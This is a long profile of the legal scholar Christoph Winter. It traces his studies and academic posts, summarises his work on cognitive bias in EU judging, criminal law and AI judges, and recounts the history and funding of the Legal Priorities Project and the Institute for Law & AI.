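# The career of Christoph Winter, founder of the Institute for Law &amp; AI

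## Who is Christoph Winter, and where did he study and work?

Christoph Winter is a legal scholar who works on the law of artificial intelligence. He directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent think tank that grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, a research nonprofit he and colleagues launched in 2020. He also has a post at the University of Cambridge, where he is Assistant Professor of Law and AI in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. These titles appear in the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Christoph Winter*, the University of Cambridge's *Dr Christoph Winter*, and the contributor page *Christoph Winter* at the American legal publication Lawfare.

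Most public information about Winter's earlier studies and work comes from biographies that he or his employers wrote. The fullest is on the website of the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), the Mexico City university whose law department he joined in 2020. The only source for most of the exact months is *Christoph Winter*, an entry in The Org, an online directory of organisations and their staff. The entry cites no source and makes at least one error, listing a Harvard post that began in February 2023 among the jobs he held before January 2020. Its dates help fill gaps, but they are weak evidence where they conflict with a university's dates.

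### Law in Berlin and London

Winter studied law as an undergraduate at Humboldt University of Berlin, the University of Sydney and King's College London. His qualification from those years is the German First State Examination, which he took in Berlin in 2013, according to The Org. The Org also lists a 2011 Humboldt diploma in legal studies, which ITAM leaves out. ITAM lists no degree or dates for his time in Sydney, so it was probably a stay abroad during his Berlin course.

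The examination has no close counterpart in Britain or the United States. It is run by the state, and passing it completes German students' university law studies but does not make them lawyers. To become lawyers, they must complete about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms, then pass a Second State Examination, which also qualifies them to become judges. A doctorate is a separate, optional research degree that graduates can take before or after the practical training.

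Felix Hanschmann, a Humboldt professor, described his own legal training in *Semesterblick Winter 2018/19* (2018), a magazine from the law faculty's association of friends, Humboldts Juristischer Freundeskreis. After the first exam, he could hardly imagine going straight on to more learning under other people's direction. He put off the practical training for as long as he could, with a doctorate and then a year as a visiting scholar at Harvard Law School. He eventually did the training in Frankfurt, found it less bad than he had feared, and passed the second exam.

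Winter's path looks similar up to the point where Hanschmann went back. According to ITAM, he has the First State Examination, an LLM (a master's degree in law) from King's and a doctorate in law from Humboldt. No published biography of him mentions the practical training, the second exam or a habilitation, the further qualification after the doctorate that German universities have traditionally expected of their professors. The Max Planck Institute's *Behavioral Law and Economics*, a report on a research group in that field, described German law schools as the main job market for the group's former postdocs in law, and the habilitation as a condition of entry. According to the report, the group's lawyers could not work on law and economics alone because of the demands of that market.

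Winter's interests were close to that group's. Early on, he wrote about behavioral economics, the study of how people's decisions depart systematically from those of a perfectly rational chooser. His biographies give no reason for his leaving Germany. Someone with his mix of subjects and no habilitation would have had a hard time getting a chair at a German law faculty, but it would be a guess to say that this is why he left.

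He took the LLM at King's in 2014-15. That year he was already working on his article *The Value of Behavioral Economics for EU Judicial Decision-Making*, published in the *German Law Journal* in 2020. Its footnotes cite an interview of 11 March 2015 with Marc van der Woude, a judge at the General Court of the European Union. According to The Org, he also worked as a research assistant at University College London (UCL) from January to June 2015. ITAM confirms that he worked for UCL but doesn't give the dates or the subject.

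Winter's doctorate examined what moral psychology implies for criminal law. ITAM dates his graduate studies in law at Humboldt to 2014-2020, while The Org gives 2019 as the year he finished. Both could be right, because German faculties commonly hold the oral examination first and confer the title only after the candidate publishes the thesis, sometimes in a later year. Neither source specifies which event its date refers to.

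### Princeton and Harvard

Winter seems to have spent most of those doctoral years outside Berlin. According to ITAM, he did graduate studies in philosophy at Princeton University in 2016-17 and in psychology at Harvard University in 2017-18. The Org lists the same two stays as visiting positions. It describes him as a "Humboldt Visiting Researcher" at Princeton, where he worked on politics and philosophy, and a "Visiting Fellow" at Harvard.

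The difference matters because "graduate studies" suggests that Winter was enrolled for a degree. A later ITAM biography gives the same impression. It says he studied law, philosophy and psychology at five universities, listing Harvard and Princeton first, but the degrees it lists are three law qualifications from Berlin and London. Most likely, he was a Humboldt doctoral candidate who went to the United States to learn philosophy and psychology for his research, much as Hanschmann had gone to Harvard, and took no degree at either university.

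Winter also spent time at the United Nations in New York. ITAM says he worked for the Codification Division, the part of the UN's legal office that helps put international law into written form. The Org calls it an internship and dates it to January to March 2017, during his Princeton year. In the acknowledgments to *The Value of Behavioral Economics for EU Judicial Decision-Making*, Winter thanks audiences at the Codification Division, a Princeton seminar, King's and Harvard Law School, so by his own account he presented the same work at nearly every place he studied or worked.

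He stayed on at Harvard as a research fellow in the Greene Lab, where the psychologist Joshua Greene's group studies moral thinking with behavioral experiments and brain imaging. According to Harvard University's *Joshua D. Greene*, much of the lab's research concerns how thinking is divided between fast, automatic processes such as gut reactions and slow, controlled ones such as reasoning, and it has applied this framework to topics including beliefs about free will and punishment. Winter, a criminal lawyer, based his 2020 article on the same distinction and cited Greene's book *Moral Tribes* to explain it.

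The dates of the fellowship are slightly uncertain. According to ITAM, he studied psychology and then stayed on as a fellow until he left for Mexico in 2020, but according to The Org, the fellowship ran from June 2017 to January 2020.

### Teaching in Berlin and Budapest

Winter also taught while he was moving between these places. ITAM lists four courses that he gave at Humboldt and "various leading universities in Eastern Europe": "Law & Intuition", "Law & Happiness", "Criminalization behind the Veil of Ignorance" and "Law, Cognition & the Rise of Artificial Intelligence". (The veil of ignorance is the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it.)

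One of the four appears in a record that Winter did not write. Humboldts Juristischer Freundeskreis reported on the law faculty's August 2018 exchange programme with Central and Eastern Europe, in which Humboldt students and their tutors spent a week at partner universities and then brought their hosts to Berlin for a second week. Winter and Antonia Juelich tutored a seminar on "Recht und Intuition" ("Law and Intuition") with Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest.

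Winter did teach the course in the right part of Europe, but he taught it jointly with a colleague during a two-week student exchange, a more modest setting than ITAM's phrase might suggest. The magazine covers only one summer. He may well have taught at other partner universities in other years, but no outside record of that has turned up.

The Org lists Winter as a lecturer at Humboldt from May 2016 to August 2019, when he was mostly at Princeton and Harvard. The exchange also helps explain this overlap, since short, intensive summer seminars would fit around his posts in America, unlike a weekly lecture course in Berlin.

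### Mexico City, with a second post at Harvard

Winter joined ITAM in 2020. The Org dates his start to January and describes the job as tenure-track, meaning that it can lead to a permanent post. ITAM lists it as full-time. His Spanish title, "Profesor Asociado", literally means "associate professor", a middle rank in the American system, but ITAM's bilingual staff entry, *Christoph Winter*, translates it as "Assistant Professor", the rank below. The English title is the safer guide to his seniority, since he had only just finished his doctorate.

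Throughout this time, he was also affiliated with Harvard's psychology department. *The Value of Behavioral Economics for EU Judicial Decision-Making*, which appeared online on 10 February 2020, lists him as an assistant professor at ITAM and a "Fellow" at Harvard. The Harvard title may be left over from the post he held until January 2020. ITAM lists him as a Visiting Scholar in Psychology for 2020-23, and the podcast Hear This Idea introduced him under that title in *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). He then became a Research Associate in the same department, in February 2023 according to The Org.

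From 2020, he had a full-time job in Mexico City, a research affiliation in Massachusetts and a new nonprofit to run. ITAM's descriptions of him show how his focus changed. ITAM described him in an earlier biography as an Assistant Professor of Legal Philosophy working on the long-term future of humanity and what law can do about threats to it, and in a later one as an Assistant Professor of Law working on the law and governance of artificial intelligence. His staff entry also lists experimental jurisprudence, which uses the methods of psychology to study how people understand legal concepts. This interest is perhaps the clearest sign of his time at Harvard.

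The later biography also lists him as Faculty Advisor to the AI Futures Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Mexico City in January and February 2024 for students and early-career people who wanted to work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Each fellow agreed on a project with a mentor and would usually write a research report on it. There were also weekly meetings and seminars. The fellows worked from an office in the Condesa district, and ITAM was their host university. There is no record of what Winter did as adviser beyond giving the programme a link to the faculty.

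### Cambridge

Winter's present university post is a regular faculty position, unlike the visiting and research affiliations he had at Harvard. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Christoph Winter* gives his title as "University Assistant Professor of Law and AI". The institute is the Cambridge body that houses the Leverhulme Centre along with two other research centres. The rank is the same as the one he had at ITAM, but the subject has moved into the job title: Mexico City hired a legal philosopher, and Cambridge has him down for law and AI. (LawAI styles him "Prof" and Cambridge "Dr". They mean the same person in the same job.)

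No public source says when Winter started at Cambridge. In autumn 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members across its three centres, including two at the Leverhulme Centre. Winter was not among them, but he could have arrived earlier or later. ITAM's later biography mentions the fellowship, so it must date from 2023 or after. It still places him in Mexico City, so he probably moved to Cambridge after it was written. No end date has been published for his ITAM or Harvard post, though his current biographies at Cambridge and LawAI mention neither.

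| Dates | Post | Basis for the dates, and other versions |
|---|---|---|
| January-June 2015 | Research assistant, University College London | The Org only |
| May 2016-August 2019 | Lecturer, Humboldt University of Berlin | The Org only; Humboldts Juristischer Freundeskreis has him as a seminar tutor in August 2018 |
| January-March 2017 | Intern, United Nations, New York | The Org; ITAM names the Codification Division, without dates |
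| June 2017-January 2020 | Research fellow in psychology, Harvard University | The Org; ITAM puts the fellowship after studies in 2017-18 |
| 2020-23 | Visiting Scholar in Psychology, Harvard University | ITAM; "Fellow" in Winter's article of February 2020 |
| From 2020 | Assistant professor ("Profesor Asociado"), ITAM | ITAM; no end date |
| From 2020 | Founder and director, Legal Priorities Project, now LawAI | The Org gives January 2020 |
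| From February 2023 | Research Associate in Psychology, Harvard University | The Org; ITAM confirms the title; no end date |
| Start date not public | Assistant Professor of Law and AI, University of Cambridge | University of Cambridge confirms the post |

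## What did his early work say about judges, criminal law and AI in court?

Two of Winter's early projects apply psychology to law, and ITAM describes them as separate pieces of work. In his doctorate, he asked which acts the state should punish. His article on the European Court of Justice is about how judges decide cases, mostly cases about trade between EU countries.

### Why he thought judges make predictable mistakes

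In *The Value of Behavioral Economics for EU Judicial Decision-Making*, Winter suggests that people may be unable to perform a judge's duties "impartially and conscientiously", as judges at the European Court of Justice swear to do. He is less concerned with judges' politics or career ambitions than with cognitive illusions, which are errors that most people make in the same direction without noticing.

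He relies heavily on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Under the older theory of expected utility, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Kahneman and Tversky found that people systematically depart from this. People feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. They also overweight small probabilities, treating a 1% chance as if it were about 5.5%.

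Wording also affects people's choices. In one experiment, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same results as deaths, only 22% chose the certain option.

Winter explains such errors by the distinction between intuitive and deliberate thought, which the Greene Lab also studies. Intuition is usually right, so experts rely on it as much as anyone else. People can't simply stop using it when a decision is important, so Winter looks for training and procedures that would limit the harm from its errors.

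His best example is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one hears. The psychologists Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler asked German judges with an average of 15 years of courtroom experience to pass sentence in a criminal case. The judges gave slightly more than 35 months on average when the prosecutor demanded 34 months in prison, and 28 months when the prosecutor demanded 12. A 22-month difference in the demands thus led to a difference of about 7 months in the sentences, roughly a third as large.

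Winter also cites a later experiment by Englich and colleagues in which participants rolled a pair of dice before sentencing, and higher rolls led to higher sentences. This effect is harder to justify than that of a prosecutor's demand, which a judge might reasonably treat as a sign of how serious the case is.

### What he wanted the European Court of Justice to change

Winter finds two likely anchors in the court's procedure. A reporting judge writes a preliminary report and the first draft of the judgment. An Advocate General, who advises the court, also gives a written opinion before the judges deliberate. Most judgments follow that opinion, though Winter accepts that this alone doesn't prove anchoring, since the opinion may simply be correct.

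The surest remedy would be for every judge to reach their own answer before reading anyone else's, but the court would then lose the time that a reporting judge saves. Winter prefers an idea from Marc van der Woude, the EU judge he interviewed, that judges should try to disprove the draft and accept it only if they fail. Winter also thinks larger panels would help, if the court had the resources for them.

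Availability bias is the tendency to think an event likely because examples come easily to mind. In a 1978 study that Winter cites, 80% of respondents thought accidents killed more people than strokes, though strokes killed about 85% more. The bias could affect the court's proportionality test, in which judges weigh a restriction on trade against a public aim such as security or environmental protection. Winter expects that after a terrorist attack, judges will overestimate the danger of another. He recommends training in behavioral economics and more economic and statistical evidence, which the court already takes more seriously in competition cases. Unlike the effect of an anchor, availability bias weakens when people are aware of it.

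Hindsight bias makes past events look more predictable than they were. Winter's example is *Schmidberger*, a 2003 case about a demonstration that closed the Brenner motorway in Austria for nearly 30 hours. The court had to decide whether the authorities had been right to allow the demonstration, given what they knew beforehand. It took account of the steps they had taken to limit the disruption. Winter objects that those steps were relevant only if the authorities had required or foreseen them when they gave permission.

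Experience and awareness do little to reduce this bias, so he proposes an "unbiased jury" whose members would not know what had happened. The court would survey them on what effects they expect a measure to have. He would use the jury only for specific factual questions like this.

His fourth example is the least convincing. Under the court's *Dassonville* formula of 1974, EU law on the free movement of goods covers any national trading rule that could hinder trade between member states, even indirectly. Almost anything can qualify, including a rule about bees that applied to 0.3% of Danish territory. Winter favours a de minimis rule, under which the court would ignore restrictions below a certain threshold and save its resources for larger ones.

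Winter suspects that zero-risk bias, an excessive preference for removing a risk completely, makes this threshold look more dangerous than it is. Figures from prospect theory suggest that leaving out 1% of cases might feel like leaving out 5.5%, or even 8.8% if the judges see it as a fall from full coverage to 99%. But those figures come from research on probabilities, and the share of cases a legal rule covers is not a probability. Winter admits this in a footnote and answers that the brain probably treats the two alike, but he cites no study that tests this.

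### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Winter acknowledges in the article that no one had yet studied these biases in the application of EU law, but he argues that they come from how human brains work, which doesn't change with the field of law.

Winter addresses the objection that real judges have more time than participants in an experiment and care more about the answer. He responds that time is always limited, that extra time doesn't help people who are unaware of a bias, and that extra detail may make some illusions stronger. He also cites an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which people still made systematic errors with two months' salary at stake.

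This is good evidence that high stakes don't eliminate bias. It is much weaker evidence of bias among three or five judges who argue over a draft and have to publish their reasons. The sentencing experiments tested individuals choosing a number, while the European Court of Justice mostly chooses between legal arguments. Group discussion might correct an anchor's effect or reinforce it, and Winter has no data from the court to show which.

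The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects more broadly that behavioral economics describes a collection of effects without a theory to explain them. Winter answers that, for reducing a bias, knowing that it occurs may matter more than knowing why. That answer is reasonable for judicial training, but it helps less with predicting which of two biases will prevail when they push a judge in opposite directions.

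The case for his proposals therefore depends on how hard they would be to carry out. Asking judges to try to refute a draft takes little effort and is probably worthwhile even if anchoring is weak at the court. A jury would be a much larger change, and Winter acknowledges that its answers would depend on how the court worded the questions. He calls his recommendations "first steps" and wants the article to provide a basis for more targeted experiments.

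### The dissertation on criminal law

Winter's doctoral work, *Metamoralisches Strafrecht* ("Metamoral Criminal Law"), is harder to assess because the only public description of its argument seems to be two sentences in his earlier ITAM biography. ITAM calls it his "first book project", based on the dissertation. Winter still listed it as a manuscript in preparation in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), a book chapter about AI judges, and no published edition has been found. German universities usually require doctoral theses to be published, so a library or university repository may well have a copy.

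According to ITAM, Winter examines what recent findings in moral psychology and neuroscience mean for theories of what should be a crime. He defends a utilitarian theory for criminal laws on modern technologies, such as AI, gene editing and factory farming. On a utilitarian view, the state should make an act a crime only if making it a crime has better consequences overall than leaving it legal. It isn't enough that the act seems wrong or disgusting.

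ITAM doesn't explain how the psychology leads to the conclusion. The reasoning probably resembles an argument by Joshua Greene, in whose Harvard lab Winter worked. Greene uses the word "metamorality" for a moral system that can settle disputes between groups with different values, and he thinks utilitarianism is the best candidate. He also argues that evolution, culture and experience have shaped our gut reactions to familiar problems, so those reactions are a decent guide to such problems but a poor guide to new ones.

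That would explain why Winter's theory is about modern technologies. Human intuitions have had no time to adapt to gene editing, and they may be only weakly affected by suffering on factory farms that most people never see. If this is his argument, it would count against bans based on revulsion alone and in favour of stricter laws where the harm is large but hidden. ITAM doesn't say which acts he would criminalise.

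The standard objection is that facts about how an intuition arises do not settle whether it is right. Even if brain scans showed that the urge to punish comes from a fast, emotional process, the person punished might still deserve it. To dismiss the urge, Winter would also have to show that such processes are unreliable on questions of this kind, which is partly a moral claim that a scan cannot establish.

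He could reply that he doesn't need to derive morality from neuroscience. If people would have an intuition whether or not it was true, having it is no evidence for it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and Winter makes a similar one about the *Dassonville* formula. He writes that anyone who feels that a de minimis rule would exclude too many cases should ask whether zero-risk bias explains the feeling and, if it does, stop trusting it.

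The reply is stronger for trade law than for morality, because one can count the cases that a threshold would exclude and compare the number with the feeling, but there is no similar way to check what a person deserves. It is also hard to know where debunking should stop. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that evolutionary debunking arguments call for drastic changes to human values. Evolution presumably also shaped the conviction that suffering is bad, which utilitarians need to keep.

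### Artificial judges

Winter ended his article on the European Court of Justice by saying that training and better procedures would never make human judges flawless, and that AI might eventually bring more fairness and consistency. He was already working on this idea and had presented it at a world congress of legal philosophers in Lucerne in 2019. In the resulting chapter, Winter compares AI with the human judges it would assist or replace, and argues that it only has to be better than they are, not perfect.

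The best-known example at the time was COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to predict reoffending. It had worse effects for black defendants than for white ones, and its maker keeps the algorithm secret. Winter takes COMPAS as proof that such systems can discriminate, and asks whether anyone can build a fairer one.

His main evidence that they can is a study of bail decisions, in which judges choose whether to jail defendants before trial. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. In simulations, it reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates and re-arrests. One version that held the rate of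 missed dates and re-arrests at the judges' level jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics.

These data come from real courts, unlike most of the evidence in the earlier article. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from them that judges give too much weight to the current charge and too little to other factors, such as the defendant's criminal record. Winter expects judges in other countries to make the same mistake, though he says this needs testing. The gains are estimates, since no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Bail also suits an algorithm unusually well because so much of it is prediction. Most judges spend much of their time on disputed facts and the meaning of laws, and the study provides little evidence about those.

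Winter sees a second benefit, which he calls "transparency of options". A bail algorithm can show voters how many more crimes to expect if courts jail fewer people, or what they would give up to treat racial groups more equally. Critics worry more that nobody can see how the system reached a particular decision. Winter answers that human judges are black boxes too, and that the reasons they publish may be rationalisations. But a defendant can challenge a judge's stated reasons on appeal, and showing voters the trade-offs doesn't replace that. Winter grants that explanations matter, but thinks seeing the trade-offs may matter more for a democracy.

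He is much more worried about what he calls advanced artificial judicial intelligence, a system that matches or surpasses humans in everything relevant to judging. Citizens might see a court without human judges as less legitimate. Legislators could then justify narrower, more specific laws that leave the system little discretion. Voters would start to blame legislators for unpopular rulings, which would give them another reason to tighten control. Power would move from the courts to the legislature until the courts were no longer independent. In the worst case, Winter thinks, AI courts could contribute to "digital authoritarianism".

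The law professor Andrew Michaels had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that without human judges, the legal profession would shrink and few people would notice abuses of power. Winter doubts this, and thinks the public might do better to pay less attention to sensational cases and more to the laws themselves. He presents his own chain of events as a risk and calls the final outcome highly uncertain.

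Winter's argument depends on AI replacing judges, but some courts have started with more modest uses. Allison Goddard, a US federal magistrate judge, keeps an AI model open on her computer as she works, according to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. The loss of legitimacy that Winter fears should be smaller as long as a human judge remains responsible for the ruling. Paar (2026) sees a deeper problem with full replacement than Winter does, arguing that AI judges would require a radical rethinking of the judiciary's role in democracy and of law itself.

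Winter ended the chapter by calling for research into safeguards, and he took up part of that task with Nicholas Hollman and David Manheim. *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence* treats AI judges as a case of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals and values that people intend. Winter, Hollman and Manheim ask how to make an artificial judge reliably follow any chosen value, and set aside why courts should value fairness or non-discrimination. The Institute for Law & AI dates the paper to October 2022, and the *American Philosophical Quarterly* published it in April 2023.

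Winter and colleagues borrow two ideas from research on AI safety. Specification means defining a system's goals so that they match what its designers want. Assurance means being able to monitor a system and correct it while it is running. The bail algorithm shows why specification is difficult, since it counts re-arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Winter and colleagues recommend that courts adopt both kinds of safeguard as their use of AI grows. Caputo's later paper, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), uses legal theory to improve alignment methods and AI to understand how law works.

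Alignment would help with an artificial judge that misunderstands its instructions. It would do less about the danger described in Winter's earlier chapter, which comes from the people who give the instructions. A legislature that wanted obedient courts could use good specification and assurance to make artificial judges follow its orders.

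## How did the Legal Priorities Project begin and become the Institute for Law &amp; AI?

LawAI grew out of a Harvard Law School group for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. When the founders announced the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) in 2020, they said the idea dated from autumn 2018. *Institute for Law and AI*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the same year.

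LawAI now uses a later date. Its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the institute's roots to Harvard Law School in 2019 and doesn't mention the effective altruism group. The Legal Priorities Project's annual report for 2022 also dates the project's start to late 2019. Both dates could be right if people discussed the idea in one year and began organising in the next.

According to LawAI, Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund. Martínez later wrote most of LPP's surveys with Winter and now teaches at the University of Chicago Law School. O'Keefe worked at OpenAI before becoming LawAI's Director of Research. Freund works at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He and Martínez still sit on LawAI's board.

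Schuett announced the project on the EA Forum on 30 August 2020. By then the founders had raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of the philanthropic group Effective Giving. They had also registered a nonprofit, hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School and run their first summer research fellowship. They were considering founding a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years, but LawAI is still independent.

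The project was small at first. The nonprofit took in $156,499 in 2020 and spent $50,388, according to *Legal Priorities Inc*, a page of tax data from the American news organisation ProPublica. Winter took no pay as its president in 2020 or 2021.

### Ranking legal problems

The founders wanted to establish a field they called legal priorities research, which involves working out which problems legal scholars should study and then doing legal research on those problems. Winter and nine co-authors set out the programme in a research agenda in January 2021.

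Winter, Schuett and colleagues argue that choosing between problems in this way is important and neglected in legal research. The reasoning is familiar from effective altruism. A scholar can work on only a few questions in a career, and some matter far more than others, so choosing well could do more good than working harder on a question chosen by habit. Winter told Hear This Idea in 2021 that the aim was to find the biggest problems in the world and see what law could do about them, rather than to solve the biggest problems within law.

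The agenda's choice of the biggest problems is based largely on longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority now. *Legal priorities research* (Winter, 2021) asks how to make a "flourishing and long-lasting future of humanity" more likely, and how to cooperate with people "whom we will never meet". The four focus areas were artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and meta-research (research about research). The agenda left space governance and animal law for later work.

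Extreme climate change was one of LPP's four areas at its launch, but it was not one of the four in the agenda. LPP returned to it in 2022 with a new chapter by Daniel Bertram.

A legal scholar who rejects longtermism could object that the ranking has little to offer them. If lawyers owe more to people alive today than to people who may exist in 500 years, housing or criminal justice might well rank above the governance of outer space. Winter replied on the podcast that prioritising "does not require" longtermism. He said scholars can rank problems by other values, but should be explicit about their methods and assumptions.

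That answers the objection to the method but not the objection to LPP's own list. Some items on the list could be justified without longtermism, since a severe pandemic or an AI disaster could kill many people alive today. LPP later cited Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman's argument that advocates should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to make the case for reducing such risks. Space governance and general legal rights for people in distant centuries are harder to justify that way.

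### Asking law professors about the far future

To test how far other legal scholars shared their concern, Martínez and Winter surveyed legal academics around the world. They asked them to rate how much their legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it ideally should. They divided future people into those living within the next 25 years, 25 to 100 years from now, and later. For comparison, they also asked about groups such as animals, people outside the country and the environment.

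Winter told Hear This Idea that the academics wanted protection to decline somewhat for people further in the future, but much less than they thought it did under existing law. For people living 100 or more years from now, he said, they wanted roughly the level of protection that living people already receive, and they thought the actual level was about a third of that. The gap was wider than for any other group in the survey.

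Martínez and Winter also asked which areas of law could help. Constitutional and environmental law scored highest, and environmental law scored higher than law as a whole, even though law as a whole can do anything environmental law can. They suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific claim more likely than a general one that includes it.

The survey is decent evidence that concern for distant generations isn't confined to effective altruists. Respondents gave their impressions of the law, so the survey doesn't measure what the law does. "A third" compares points on a rating scale, so it doesn't mean that the law would have to do three times as much. A professor can also want strong protection for people in the year 2200 and still oppose any particular tax or ban that would provide it. And academics who care about future generations may have been more willing to answer.

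Wide support for legal protection also doesn't settle what kind would work. On that question, Winter drew on a working paper by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, who counted 81 constitutions in force that protect future generations. Some provisions were never carried out, including the funds for future generations that Nigeria and South Sudan wrote into their constitutions. Winter stressed that he was guessing, but he thought the best approach was to argue that existing fundamental rights apply regardless of when a person lives. He was also drawn to the courts, because future people can't vote and other longtermists were already concentrating on legislators.

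### What early funders thought

Two grants in 2021 funded LPP's first substantial staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $265,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for general support. The fund's process tends to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the grant doesn't necessarily mean that all six advisers in the round rated LPP highly.

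The other grant was $135,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, Daniel Eth, a guest manager, praised the research agenda as clear and careful, and thought it presented strange-sounding ideas in a way that wouldn't put readers off. But he was "not completely sold" on LPP's plan to influence policymakers through academic work. He thought principled academic arguments rarely cause governments to adopt a policy, even when politicians cite them afterwards. He backed the grant because the plan was plausible enough to try and little would probably be lost if it failed.

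Eth was sympathetic to longtermism, so his view was not detached, but outside assessments of LPP are scarce. The closest to an academic assessment is "Existential Advocacy", in which the legal scholar John Bliss studies lawyers and other advocates who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Bliss compares them with earlier movements for legal change and considers how effective and ethical their methods are. But he spent a year at LPP as a senior research fellow and is now a research affiliate of LawAI, and LPP listed the article among its own papers for 2022.

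### A productive year, and the collapse of FTX

By 2022 the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff, 3.6 of them researchers. In its annual report, it counted seven peer-reviewed papers accepted that year and seven new working papers. It said this was much more than legal research groups of its size usually produce, but gave no figures for other groups. The seven accepted papers seem to include two book chapters that Matthijs Maas, a new senior research fellow in law and AI, had mostly written before he joined.

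LPP put much effort into attracting newcomers to its ideas. It held a conference on longtermism and law with the University of Hamburg, and a writing competition with prizes of up to $30,000 for work on how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic risks. Winter taught a course on "Law & Effective Altruism" at ITAM. The largest event was a one-week Summer Institute in Oxford, designed for people with less exposure to LPP's ideas, which received 473 applications for 35 places. About 85% of applicants knew little or nothing about longtermism, but only 40% of attendees were such newcomers.

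The annual report also describes several problems. LPP advertised four senior research posts and received 79 applications, but hired only Maas because few experienced lawyers knew the subject. Staff argued for months about how their research would lead to change, which sometimes left them unsure how their own goals fitted in. They repeatedly postponed an update to the research agenda. After September, LPP paused most of its outreach because it had too few people to run it.

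Funding was a more serious worry. According to the EA Forum, the FTX Future Fund had given LPP nearly $1.2 million by July 2022. The fund's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's biggest donors. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund's staff resigned the same day and said the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments.

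No known primary record confirms the $1.2 million or shows how much of it LPP received. If all of it arrived in 2022, it made up about four-fifths of LPP's income that year. LPP gave no figure in its public annual report but said it relied too heavily on a few large donors in effective altruism.

The collapse may show up in LPP's tax data. LPP's net assets fell by about $502,000 in 2023, but its spending exceeded its income by only about $153,000. Returning a grant, or writing off one that never arrived, could explain the remaining $348,000 or so, but so could an unrelated accounting correction.

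| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

At the end of 2023, LPP had less than three months' spending in reserve. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given it $170,000 for general support, and gave another $75,000 for a summer fellowship in law and AI. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project*, a page in a database of grants, dates the general grant to June 2023. Open Philanthropy also gave $34,000 for research on lawsuits in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety.

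### From future generations to AI

LPP announced in its 2022 report, published in 2023, that AI would become more central to its work, mainly because its researchers now expected very powerful AI much sooner. They said they had not foreseen this change two and a half years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also made lawyers and policymakers take AI seriously, and researchers were beginning to agree on useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power.

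LPP also gave two reasons that had less to do with AI. It wrote that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work since the FTX crisis. It also thought it had largely made the case that protecting future generations was common sense, so more research on that would achieve less. It planned fewer studies of the kind Martínez and Winter had done with law professors, and more short reports on specific AI policies, especially in the United States, where it expected developers to build the most advanced systems.

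LawAI now says that its founders looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design and became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge and that too few people were doing rigorous legal work on it. This simpler explanation fits the earlier account but leaves out the reputation of longtermism. FTX's collapse can't be the whole explanation either, since LPP hired Maas to work on AI law through a recruitment round that opened in early 2022, months before the exchange failed.

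LPP changed its name as well as its subject, but no date for the name change has been found. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* entry for the fellowship grant, dated August 2023, still uses the old name, so the change probably came later. The legal entity kept its name and filed its 2024 taxes as Legal Priorities Inc. LawAI now describes its mission in terms of security, welfare and the rule of law, without mentioning future generations, so someone who dislikes longtermism or has never heard of it could support that mission.

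### LawAI in 2025

The new organisation's income rose to $7.85 million in 2024, about eight times the previous year's. Almost all of it came from donations, and $151,273 was payment for services. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a commercial summary of tax filings, attributes about $5 million over 2023 and 2024 to the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust manages charitable accounts on behalf of donors, so the filings don't reveal whose money it was. LawAI describes its funders as a diverse group and says that donations keep it free of commercial and political influence. Outsiders could judge these claims more easily if they knew who the largest donors were.

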